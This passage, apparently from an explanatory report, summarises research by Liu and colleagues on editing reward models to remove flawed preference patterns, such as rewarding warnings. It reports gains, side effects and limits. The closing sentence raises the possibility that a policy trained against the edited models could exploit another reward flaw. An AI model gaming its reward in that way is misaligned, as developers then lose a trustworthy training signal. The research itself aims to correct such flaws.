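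For each reward model, they edited out its three or four weakest legal patterns, using about 20 training pairs for each. They report that on new pairs with these flaws, the edited models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average, although the paper's individual results average about 24. Fine-tuning the models on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data helped much less. The edits also made some other results worse. For example, one model's accuracy on a separate set of hard mathematics comparisons fell from 36% to 29%.

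The method could correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because the developer can edit each member with the same examples. But someone must first notice the flaw and write those examples, and the developer needs access to each model's internal values. The edit can also remove something useful. If warnings and real caution raise a harmlessness score along nearly the same direction, removing the effect of warnings also weakens the effect of caution and shifts the trade-off towards helpfulness. Liu and colleagues tested the edited models only on fixed pairs, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against them would behave better or exploit another flaw.
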